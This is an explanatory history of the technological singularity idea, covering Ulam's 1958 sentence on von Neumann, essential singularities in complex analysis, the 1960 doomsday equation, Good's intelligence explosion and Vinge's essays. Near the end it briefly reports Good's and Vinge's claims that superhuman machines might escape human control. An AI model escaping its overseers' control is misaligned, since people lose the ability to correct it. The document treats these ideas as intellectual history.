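# Von Neumann's "essential singularity" and the origin of the technological singularity idea

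## What Ulam wrote about von Neumann in 1957 and 1958

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes life so fast and so deeply that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. In most versions, that technology is artificial intelligence more capable than any human. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term this meaning late in the twentieth century, but many accounts trace the idea further back, to the mathematician John von Neumann. The case for von Neumann rests on a single 44-word sentence written by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. It appears in Ulam's memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), and reports a conversation about the acceleration of technology.

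### The two men

John von Neumann (1903–1957) grew up in Budapest, the son of a banker, and made his name in his twenties with work on set theory and the mathematics of quantum mechanics. In a 1928 paper he proved the central theorem of game theory, the mathematical study of strategy between opponents. He became a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933. During the Second World War he advised the Los Alamos laboratory on the atomic bomb. The size of the calculations there drew him into electronic computing, and in 1944 and 1945 he worked out how one machine with fixed wiring could solve many different problems by following coded instructions. Late in life he began a general theory of automata to cover both computing machines and living organisms. He died of cancer in Washington on 8 February 1957, aged 53.

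Stanislaw Ulam (1909–1984) came from Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine). He spent much of his career at Los Alamos, where he had the idea that made the hydrogen bomb workable and invented the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the results of hard calculations by running many random trials. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Adventures of a Mathematician* (2021), an article that shares its title with Ulam's memoir, he first wrote to von Neumann in 1934 about a problem in measure theory. They met the next year at the Warsaw railway station, and Ulam came to Princeton that winter on a $300 stipend from the Institute. They remained close until von Neumann's death. Much of their friendship consisted of talk. On a bench in Central Park, they once discussed the secret result of the first hydrogen bomb test, and Ulam came away with clearer ideas about cellular automata, which are grids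 of simple cells that change state by fixed rules.

### The sentence on page 5

The American Mathematical Society devoted part 2 of its May 1958 *Bulletin* (volume 64, number 3) to von Neumann's memory. Specialists covered his work field by field, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote about automata. Ulam wrote the general account, which fills pages 1 to 49. About the first seven pages describe von Neumann's life and character, and most of the rest surveys his mathematics and lists his publications. The sentence about the singularity is on page 5, in the character sketch.

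Ulam's sentence about the singularity opens with the words "One conversation centered on". He gives no date or place and does not say who else was talking. Elsewhere in the essay he often puts himself in the scene, writing that von Neumann "told me" or "turned to me and said" something, but he does not do so here. He was presumably present, since he cites nobody else for the story, but the wording would also fit a discussion among several friends. With "centered on", Ulam gives the subject of the conversation without attributing any particular statement to anyone.

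The conversation was about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and "changes in the mode of human life". Ulam writes that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity", a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit at all. He is guarded, saying only that things appear to be approaching such a point, and "some" leaves open what kind of point it is. He also uses the present tense, although the conversation was in the past, so the clause, read strictly, is his own description of technological progress in 1958. Readers credit the thought to von Neumann only because it appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's opinions.

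The singularity would fall "in the history of the race", by which Ulam means the human race. He uses the same phrase on page 39, where he compares nuclear energy with every earlier discovery. Beyond the singularity "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The words "as we know them" limit the prediction to the end of familiar human affairs, rather than of all human affairs. Either an atomic war or a transformation that people survived and even welcomed would fit that description.

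The sentence about the singularity ends a paragraph about the value people place on mathematics. Ulam writes that von Neumann knew mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards, and that he once worried civilization might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam then quotes him: "The interests of humanity may change", and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The singularity sentence follows and broadens this worry, since people's esteem for pure mathematics may not last if the whole mode of human life is changing ever faster. The next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humor.

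Nothing on the page concerns computers. Ulam discusses them at length some twenty-five pages later, and he ranks the theory of automata among von Neumann's most fertile ideas. He expects the machines to provide new methods for mathematics and physics, and the theory of automata to provide a first formal description of organisms and the nervous system. He never suggests that a machine might outthink its builders, and he never refers back to the conversation on page 5. He does, however, write on page 39 that von Neumann "strongly believed" the release of nuclear energy would change human society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery. Ulam also mentions the control of climate, citing von Neumann's magazine essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955).

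### Whose words they are

Ulam introduced the direct quotation with a colon and put it in quotation marks. He did neither for the adjacent sentence about the singularity, although he had just shown that he would quote von Neumann when he thought he had the words. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) reflects this distinction by saying that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann. Ananyo Bhattacharya goes further in an extract from his biography of von Neumann, Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, which describes von Neumann as "coining the term" in conversation with Ulam. That may be what happened, but Ulam's essay doesn't establish either that von Neumann chose the word or that Ulam was the person he was talking to.

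Several details suggest that the wording is Ulam's. Ulam himself writes "the history of the race" on page 39, whereas a remark he quotes from von Neumann on page 38 has "the human race". The end of the sentence also resembles his later prose. In his memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), he recalls planning a book on von Neumann and thinking of how a few mathematicians and physicists had changed aspects of "the world as we know it". He marvels that scribbles on a blackboard "could change the course of human affairs".

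Ulam also liked to describe people and events in mathematical terms. On page 6, less than a page after the singularity passage, he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. It belongs to the same branch of mathematics as the essential singularity. On page 20 he reports another conversation with von Neumann about runaway growth. Ulam "advanced the fear" of a "Malthusian divergence", in which science and technology would grow geometrically and mathematics only arithmetically, and von Neumann answered that this might indeed be the case. This is the only comparable exchange in which Ulam says who contributed what, and the mathematical image was his own.

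Some evidence points the other way. Ulam recalls that von Neumann enjoyed making "comments on historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation", and the phrase "essential singularity" fits that description rather well. He also liked grand scientific images of catastrophe. Bhattacharya reports that shortly after Hiroshima, von Neumann suggested, half seriously, that exploding stars were advanced civilizations that had ended in "cosmic suicide".

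The structure of the sentence, then, is probably Ulam's. The phrase that made it famous, "essential singularity", could have come from either man, since any mathematician of their generation would have known the term. Ulam may have kept it because it was the one striking expression he remembered, or supplied it himself because it fitted what he remembered of the argument.

### Von Neumann as a forecaster

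On the page after the singularity sentence, Ulam gives a mixed assessment of von Neumann's predictions. His guesses about the political events that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were mostly "amazingly correct". After 1945 he thought another calamity was extremely likely, and almost at once, but this "proved fortunately wrong". Ulam suspects that von Neumann took too rational a view of historical events, possibly because he relied too heavily on game theory. Much later in the essay, Ulam adds that von Neumann had correctly believed, as a very young man, that nuclear energy would become available and change human activities within his lifetime.

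Ulam does not list the singularity among these forecasts, give a date for it, or say how likely von Neumann thought it was. The remarks on page 6 still matter to anyone using the sentence as a prediction, because Ulam, who recorded it, thought that a sense of impending catastrophe had already misled von Neumann once.

### The draft of December 1957

The Institute for Advanced Study has kept a typescript of the essay and the letters that went with it, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Robert Oppenheimer had known von Neumann both at the Los Alamos laboratory, which he directed during the war, and at the Institute, which he directed by this time. On 30 December 1957 Ulam told him that he was sending a "tentative and preliminary first draft". Ulam said that "it was written in haste and it is still uncorrected" because he had to meet the journal's deadline, but that there would be time for changes.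 He asked especially what to leave out or add.

Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958. He thought the article beautifully done, liked how it alternated between the intimate and the formal, and wrote, "I would not change a word." The *Bulletin* recorded the essay as received on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death.

The sentence is on page 8 of the typescript, worded exactly as in print, but the text around it changed. In the passage on forecasting, the typescript has "analytic prolongation" where the printed essay has "analytic continuation". The printed version also adds an anecdote about a journey past Civil War battlefields, and a remark about the mathematicians who had influenced von Neumann has moved to page 5, three paragraphs above the one that ends with the singularity. Haste may explain why the sentence is so vague about the occasion, but Ulam evidently saw no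 need to correct it when he revised these pages.

Oppenheimer's approval adds less than it might seem to, because in his short, warm letter he questioned nothing, including a passage in which Ulam had made a mistake. Ulam wrote in the typescript that von Neumann stopped in Warsaw in the summer of 1935 on his way "to" a meeting in Moscow. Von Neumann was on his way back, and the printed essay has this right. Ulam and von Neumann first met on this journey.

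### How good a witness Ulam was

That slip is typical of the errors in the essay, which are small and concern dates and sequence. Ulam writes of a friendship of 25 years, but only about 22 years separate his first letter from von Neumann's death. He dates von Neumann's first paper to 1922 and says von Neumann was "not quite eighteen" when it appeared, but by the birth date Ulam gives, von Neumann had turned eighteen at the end of 1921. Ulam could misplace a year or two and still be right about the general subject of a conversation, but these errors make him a less reliable source for an exact phrase, particularly one he does not present as a quotation.

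Ulam wrote within eleven months of von Neumann's death, but he could have been recalling a conversation from any time in the two decades before it. He had no theory of the singularity to promote. He gave the matter one sentence, drew no conclusion from it and went on to the jokes, so he had no obvious motive for improving the story. It is reasonable to believe that von Neumann took part in a conversation about accelerating technology, and that somebody in it, or Ulam in recalling it, compared the outcome to a singularity, but the essay cannot support much more.

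A second account would help, but nobody seems to have found one. Vinge and Bhattacharya both rely on the 1958 wording. Ulam may have mentioned the subject again in his 1976 memoir, listed in MacTutor's *Stanisław Ulam Books*, or in *Science, Computers, and People*, a collection of his essays published in 1986, after his death. If he did, later writers have not used it in their accounts of the term.

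The nearest parallel comes from von Neumann's second wife, Klari. *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (The Economist, 2021) retells her story from 1945, when he was working on the bomb at Los Alamos. Exhausted, he told her that the new energy source would make scientists "the most hated and also the most wanted citizens" anywhere. He added that the computer would one day matter even more, and might be more dangerous. Unlike Ulam's sentence, this story connects the computer with a great change in human affairs. But the retelling does not mention a singularity or ever faster progress, and it concerns a private talk with Klari, so it cannot confirm the conversation that Ulam described.

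## What the phrase could have meant in the 1950s

The phrase "essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. It corresponds to the point on a plane that is a units across and b units up, and its size is its distance from zero. The phrase was already old by the 1950s. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Casorati-Sokhotskii-Weierstrass theorem* dates the basic theorem about essential singularities to 1868 and mentions an earlier proof in a book of 1859.

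### Three kinds of singularity

A singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. In *Complex Analysis Notes*, Lee sorts isolated singularities (those with no others close by) by how the function behaves as its input approaches the point.

At a removable singularity, the function approaches a finite value. The function (z² − 1)/(z − 1) has no value at z = 1, where the formula gives 0/0, but everywhere else it equals z + 1. Setting its value there to 2 removes the singularity. At a pole, the size of the function goes to infinity as z approaches the point from any direction. The function 1/z has size 10 at every point 0.1 away from zero, and size 100 at every point 0.01 away. At an essential singularity, the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

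The standard example is e^(1/z) near zero, where e is about 2.718. At a distance of 0.1 from zero, the function's value depends heavily on direction. At z = 0.1 it equals e^10, or about 22,026. At z = −0.1 it equals e^(−10), or about 0.000045. At z = 0.1i the exponent is −10i, and the function has size 1, because e raised to a purely imaginary power always does. The values are even further apart closer to zero. At a distance of 0.01, the same three directions give a number with 44 digits before the decimal point, a number with 43 zeros after it, and a number of size 1 again.

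Two theorems, both stated in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*, describe this behavior in general. According to the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, within any circle around an essential singularity, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. By Picard's great theorem, which is stronger, the function takes every value infinitely often inside the circle, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is zero. The function takes the value 1, for instance, at 1/(2πi), 1/(4πi), 1/(6πi) and so on, points that approach zero. You can therefore infer almost nothing about the output from knowing that the input is very close to the singularity.

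If a function has a pole at zero, multiplying it by a high enough power of z removes the singularity. This doesn't work for e^(1/z), which is the sum 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + ..., because the powers of 1/z go on forever and no power of z is high enough to cancel them all.

### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that doesn't

People often picture a technological singularity as a growth curve that rises until it is vertical. Whether a curve ever becomes vertical depends on how its growth rate changes.

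Suppose first that a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so dx/dt = x, and starts at 1. The solution is x = e^t. This is exponential growth, which doubles x every 0.69 units of time, forever. The value of x becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Now suppose dx/dt = x². The percentage growth rate is then x, so it rises as the quantity grows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* (2011) solves this equation by separating the variables. Dividing by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t + C. Since x = 1 when t = 0, C is −1 and x = 1/(1 − t). This is hyperbolic growth, which also appears in a famous 1960 "doomsday" formula for world population. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1.

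| Time t | Exponential, e^t | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve, however, ends in a pole rather than an essential singularity. It approaches infinity predictably, so an observer who knows the formula and sees that x has reached 100 also knows that exactly 0.01 units of time remain. After the pole, the formula gives x = −10 at t = 1.1, which makes no sense for a quantity that can only grow. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes, concludes that no physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being an accurate model before the pole.

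Exponential growth has no singularity at any finite date, although, as Lee notes, e^z does have an essential singularity "at infinity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil's later singularity, which rests on exponential growth, therefore can't be a point where the curve becomes infinite. Von Neumann put a number on only one growth rate, and it was also exponential. In *Defense in Atomic War*, an article from about 1955, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. He called this astounding, but growth with a constant doubling time doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

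### How literally to take "essential"

Taken literally, "essential" suggests a loss of predictability more than infinite speed. A mathematician who wanted to convey infinite speed could have said "pole", or just "singularity". The literal sense also fits Ulam's image of von Neumann forecasting by "analytic continuation", since extending a known curve fails at a point where the curve has no limit.

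The picture needs some adjustment because history runs along a line, not over a plane. Along the negative numbers, e^(1/z) simply tends to zero as z approaches zero. A better model is sin(1/(1 − t)), which has an essential singularity at t = 1. As t nears 1, the function swings between −1 and 1 infinitely many times, faster and faster, without settling on a final value. This is a decent image of accelerating change with no foreseeable outcome, but nothing suggests that either man had a particular function in mind.

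Alternatively, "essential" may have been just an ordinary adjective meaning "fundamental". Both men used it that way. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay, von Neumann wrote that the industrial revolution had reached a limit on "an essential safety factor", and Ulam wrote of working out "the essential consequences" of a bomb design. The sentence about the singularity names no quantity that could become infinite or fail to approach a limit. It may mean only that technology was heading for some radical break, with the mathematical language added for effect.

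But Ulam was writing for mathematicians and was almost certainly aware of the technical meaning. He most likely used the term figuratively, intending some of its technical sense but not its precision. If so, the theorems support the general idea that extrapolation fails, but we can't infer from them what von Neumann expected to happen.

### The argument of "Can We Survive Technology?"

The *Fortune* essay is a better guide to that, since it is von Neumann's fullest published statement on accelerating technology. Ulam knew the essay. He lists it as item 120 in his bibliography of von Neumann's work and describes it on page 30 of the memorial essay. According to Ulam, von Neumann speculated in the *Fortune* essay that nuclear energy could change the circulation of the atmosphere on the scale of "the great globe itself". But von Neumann applied that phrase to the effects of modern technology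 in general, and his examples of climate control did not depend on nuclear energy. Ulam had the subject right but made another small slip when he combined these separate points.

Since the eighteenth century, industry had gained cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. Von Neumann argued that people had mostly used these gains to carry out larger operations in the same time, rather than the same operations in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities and do not change. As a result, businesses, armies and states had spread over larger areas. This room to expand was the "safety factor", because it had absorbed the tensions that technology created. But the Earth is finite, and von Neumann thought that expansion had reached its limit or come very close.

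War was the clearest example. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. A minor invention might decide a war before the other side had time to devise a defense. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end.

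He then turned to technologies with peaceful uses. Within a few decades nuclear power might make energy free, "just like the unmetered air". Automatic machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were already performing millions of actions per second with only a few errors a day or week, and he had no doubt that they would take on industrial control and economic planning. The most dramatic prospect was climate control. He thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Deliberate intervention, such as spreading a thin layer of colored matter over ice to melt it, would cost about as much as building a railway system, and it could also become a weapon. Because a measure in one region would affect the weather in others, climate control would bind nations together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war.

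Von Neumann rejected banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Even military secrecy, which tries to keep one part of science apart from the rest, works for only perhaps five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, since anyone who broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority able to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He considered the cultural objection most important, that industrial civilization would not accept such restraint unless the disasters it feared had already happened. Even the recent world wars had not disillusioned people enough.

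Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted it would happen, because revulsion at the First World War had failed to prevent a second one twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political institutions, which he did not describe. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He noted that humanity had come through similar tests before, with varying amounts of trouble, and said that we could specify in advance only the qualities it would need, which were "patience, flexibility, intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, suspects that this is the smartest man in the world admitting he isn't sure what to do.

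### An end of predictability, or a crisis of scale

Parts of the essay support the idea that the singularity meant a general end of predictability. Von Neumann insists that nobody can work out the social effects of new technology in advance, and that most first guesses about them are wrong. But he says this about all technological change, including the smaller changes of the past, and does not describe a future point at which foresight suddenly fails. He also makes many forecasts himself, and his remark that people have survived similar tests before is hard to reconcile with a break beyond which familiar human affairs could not continue.

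The essay gives more support to reading the phrase as a crisis of scale and weapons on a finite planet. It offers a reason, missing from Ulam's sentence, why acceleration should lead to a break instead of more acceleration. For two centuries people had absorbed faster technology by spreading out, which they could no longer do once they had filled the globe. This reading also fits the unrivaled importance von Neumann attached to nuclear energy.

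This reading also has weaknesses. The paragraph containing Ulam's sentence is about the value of abstract science and mentions neither war nor the size of the Earth. If the undated conversation took place in the 1930s, it came before the bomb and long before the essay. And a process that runs out of room has reached a ceiling, which mathematicians would not call a singularity of any kind.

Still, the two ideas fit together easily, with the shortage of room causing the crisis and unpredictability being one of its effects. If the conversation took place in the 1950s, it very probably covered some of the same topics as the essay. Vinge later reached a similar view, that von Neumann was thinking of normal technological progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

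### Machines that build better machines

There is nevertheless a case, based on von Neumann's theory of automata, that the phrase referred to machines that surpass people. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann discussed a paradox. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. Yet living things have evolved from much simpler ancestors.

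To solve this problem, he imagined machines floating among spare parts. One machine, A, reads a coded description of any other machine and builds it. Another, B, copies descriptions. If the combination of A and B has a description of itself, it can build a second combination and give it a copy of the description. Machines that reproduce this way lose no complexity. A change in the description can pass to the next generation, as a mutation does, which makes evolution possible.

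Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, but that above this size the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He used complexity to mean the ability to do difficult things, and not just the number of parts. This is the closest of his known statements to the later idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.

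The resemblance is limited, because von Neumann did not say how fast the machines would improve or compare them with people. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that his real aim was a logical theory of life that would explain how evolution gets started. He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions, far more than the machines in his *Fortune* essay contained, although the figure depends on what counts as a part. In the same lectures he suggested that engineers might already be near the limit of what they could build without a much better theory of information, but added that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

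The comparison of brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's unfinished book, which Yale University Press published in 1958, does not amount to a forecast that machines will overtake people. He wrote the book for lectures that Yale had invited him to give early in 1955, according to his widow's preface in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) summarizes the comparison. Neurons are much slower than vacuum tubes or transistors, but they are smaller, use less power and are far more numerous. A computer may work through ten million steps in sequence, while the brain presumably does many things at once. Von Neumann also suspected that the brain's internal language differs greatly from the mathematics people write down. The comparison does treat brains and computers as things that one theory might cover,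 which any argument about machines overtaking people requires.

Such a forecast would have fit naturally in the *Fortune* essay. Von Neumann had given the Illinois lectures more than five years earlier, and the essay already speculated about free energy and artificial ice ages. Yet he presented automation as a matter of control and planning. His whole argument assumed that human reaction times would continue to set the pace, which would fail if machines took over the decisions. He mentioned machines that performed millions of actions per second, but did not draw that conclusion.

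The omission from the essay is not decisive, because von Neumann was writing about the next twenty-five years and may have thought such machines much further off. He had also told Klari in 1945 that the computer might prove more dangerous than the bomb. But Ulam, writing in 1958 without that time limit, didn't make the connection either. Nor did Shannon, who described the critical size above which machines could reproduce and even evolve but didn't discuss what this might mean for human affairs.

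## How Vinge coined the term and then found Ulam's sentence, 1958 to 2005

Ulam's sentence seems to have attracted almost no attention for thirty-five years, though the essay containing it was easy to find and people writing about von Neumann were still citing it around 1980. Steve Heims's joint biography of von Neumann and Norbert Wiener (1980) or Norman Macrae's biography of von Neumann (1992) may have repeated the anecdote. But no known writer before 1993 used the sentence as a statement about where technology was heading. When Vinge did so in 1993, his references listed Ulam's essay and neither biography.

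The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *singularity* is from Vinge in 1983, and the editors are still looking for earlier ones. This is weak evidence that nobody used the term this way before him, since everyone could easily have missed a quotation in a 1960s magazine. But it is consistent with Ulam's sentence having drawn little notice, as it was a passing remark in an essay that most people probably read for the mathematics.

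### A formula for doomsday

Meanwhile, other people reached similar ideas by different routes. On 4 November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They started from the observation that crowding slows the growth of most populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can communicate and cooperate, however, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment. The three therefore assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the population, which produces hyperbolic growth. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and got

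N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. In mid-November 2026 the divisor reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is practically a pole.

For the start of 1960, the divisor is 66.87^0.99, or about 64.1, and the formula gives 2.79 billion people, compared with an actual population of roughly 3 billion. For the start of 2025, the divisor is 1.86 and the formula gives 96 billion, nearly twelve times the actual population of just over 8 billion.

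The formula stayed accurate for longer than one might expect. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby could still title an article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern says its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The predicted date has now passed, and many governments worry more about falling birth rates.

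Von Foerster probably never believed in it. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster. He says the aim was to show that extrapolation fails when people can adapt, and to urge them to adapt before the planet's limits forced them to. The end of the article supports him, because there the three propose a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady, which would have required roughly halving the birth rate of 1960. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the three argue for that choice in the article.

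The resemblance to Ulam's sentence is closer than the paper's subject suggests. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote of "the interesting singularity" expected around 2027, applying the word to a dated event in human history more than twenty years before Vinge did. They also described humanity as a single player in a game against nature, which is the language of von Neumann's game theory, and they worked at the university where he had lectured on automata in 1949. Yet they cited neither von Neumann nor Ulam, and they could have arrived at the term without reading Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, because any hyperbolic curve has a singularity. Theirs was also a singularity in the number of people. They thought technology had always kept pace with population and saw no reason for it to stop.

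### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism without using the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

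Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The definition guarantees that the machine could improve on human designs, but not that the improvements would keep coming quickly. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find. Still, Good had given a reason why progress might escape human control.

Good cited three of his own earlier papers for the idea, and no link to Ulam's sentence is known. His argument is closer to von Neumann's lectures on machines that build more complex machines, but Burks's edition of the lectures did not appear until 1966.

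### From a panel to a novel

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) brought the word "singularity" and the mechanism together. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to concentrate on writing, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. He had long written about raised intelligence. The hero of his story *Bookworm, Run!* (1966) is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level.

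Vinge said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and the results would be "in some sense unknowable". In a 2008 interview published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said the panel was at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University and recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec objected only to the term. Moravec said that someone taking part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he himself intended "to ride that curve".

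Moravec's objection is a good one, because unintelligibility depends on who is trying to understand, whereas a pole is infinite for everybody. Vinge later granted part of it, saying that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became more intelligent along the way.

No recording or transcript of the panel seems to have surfaced, so the 1982 date rests on Vinge's memory. The earliest printed source is his opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In about 900 words, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", and people could no more see past it than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". There, general relativity predicts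 infinite curvature and can no longer describe what happens. Vinge borrowed the inability to see further, not the infinity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he likewise said that he used the word because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

The column was partly about a problem for science-fiction writers like Vinge. He thought the prospect already troubled them because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. This nearly reverses von Neumann's concerns, since in the 1950s nuclear war was one of the most likely ways for familiar human affairs to end.

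In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way around the problem. His characters spend a vast stretch of time in suspended animation, and according to the SF Encyclopedia, the human Singularity apparently took place while they were away. They return to a world without the rest of humanity and can only guess at what happened.

Other writers had picked up the term by the end of the 1980s, and its meaning had begun to change. In a story in *Analog* in April 1989, Marc Stiegler credited the Singularity to Vinge but described it as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This definition, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, leaves out superhuman intelligence. It is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column, although nothing suggests that Stiegler had read Ulam.

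### Finding the obituary

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, appeared in a magazine the following winter.

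Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might be linked to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain. Whichever came first, greater intelligence would drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in even less time. He compared this to the origin of human beings. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected another speedup of that kind, and he called the result a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded".

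Immediately afterward, Vinge writes that very few people saw the singularity coming in the 1950s, and he quotes Ulam's sentence in full as a paraphrase of von Neumann. In the next line he says that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but a paraphrase cannot show that von Neumann used the word himself. The habit of crediting him with it may well have begun here.

In a January 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, Vinge explained how he came across the sentence. After NASA invited him to speak, in 1992 or 1993, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors", and he mentioned the obituary as one he found. On this account, Ulam or von Neumann used the word "singularity" about technology in the 1950s, Vinge used it again in 1982 for his own reasons, and he connected the two uses about a decade later.

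### Could he have seen it earlier?

The account depends on Vinge's memory, and there is some reason to doubt it. He was a mathematician, and Ulam's essay was a well-known article about a famous mathematician in a journal that any mathematics library would hold. Nobody can rule out that he read it as a student, forgot it and later produced the word as his own, perhaps without realizing it.

Vinge probably did not borrow the term from Ulam, judging by what he wrote in 1983. His image came from physics, while Ulam's came from complex analysis. Vinge had a definite cause in mind, which Ulam's sentence lacks, and he neither used the word "essential" nor began from accelerating progress. He also did not need a source for the word, because science-fiction readers already knew about black holes. In 1993 he printed Ulam's sentence in full on the opening pages of his best-known essay, which he would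 probably not have done if he had wanted to hide a debt.

It is less clear how Vinge found Ulam's sentence. He lists the essay as "Tribute to John von Neumann", which is not its title, although the volume, date and page numbers are correct. He may have misremembered the title, or he may have taken the reference from another writer. In the second case, someone who remains unidentified had noticed the sentence before 1993.

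After that, many readers came across the sentence through Vinge. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, one member suggested that Lem had anticipated Vinge in 1970 and asked whether anyone had anticipated Lem. Someone replied that von Neumann had, and copied the sentence from Vinge's article.

### What Vinge thought was missing

Vinge never claimed that von Neumann had held the same theory. In the 1993 paper he judged that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He credited Good with the idea of the runaway but complained that Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that a machine of that kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

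Vinge expected the two kinds of progress to end differently. If nobody created superhuman intelligence, he thought, normal progress would never reach a singularity. Hardware improvements would level off early in the twenty-first century because people could not automate the design work needed to continue them, leaving "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He compared this with the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had described in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), a comfortable era in which progress comes to an end.

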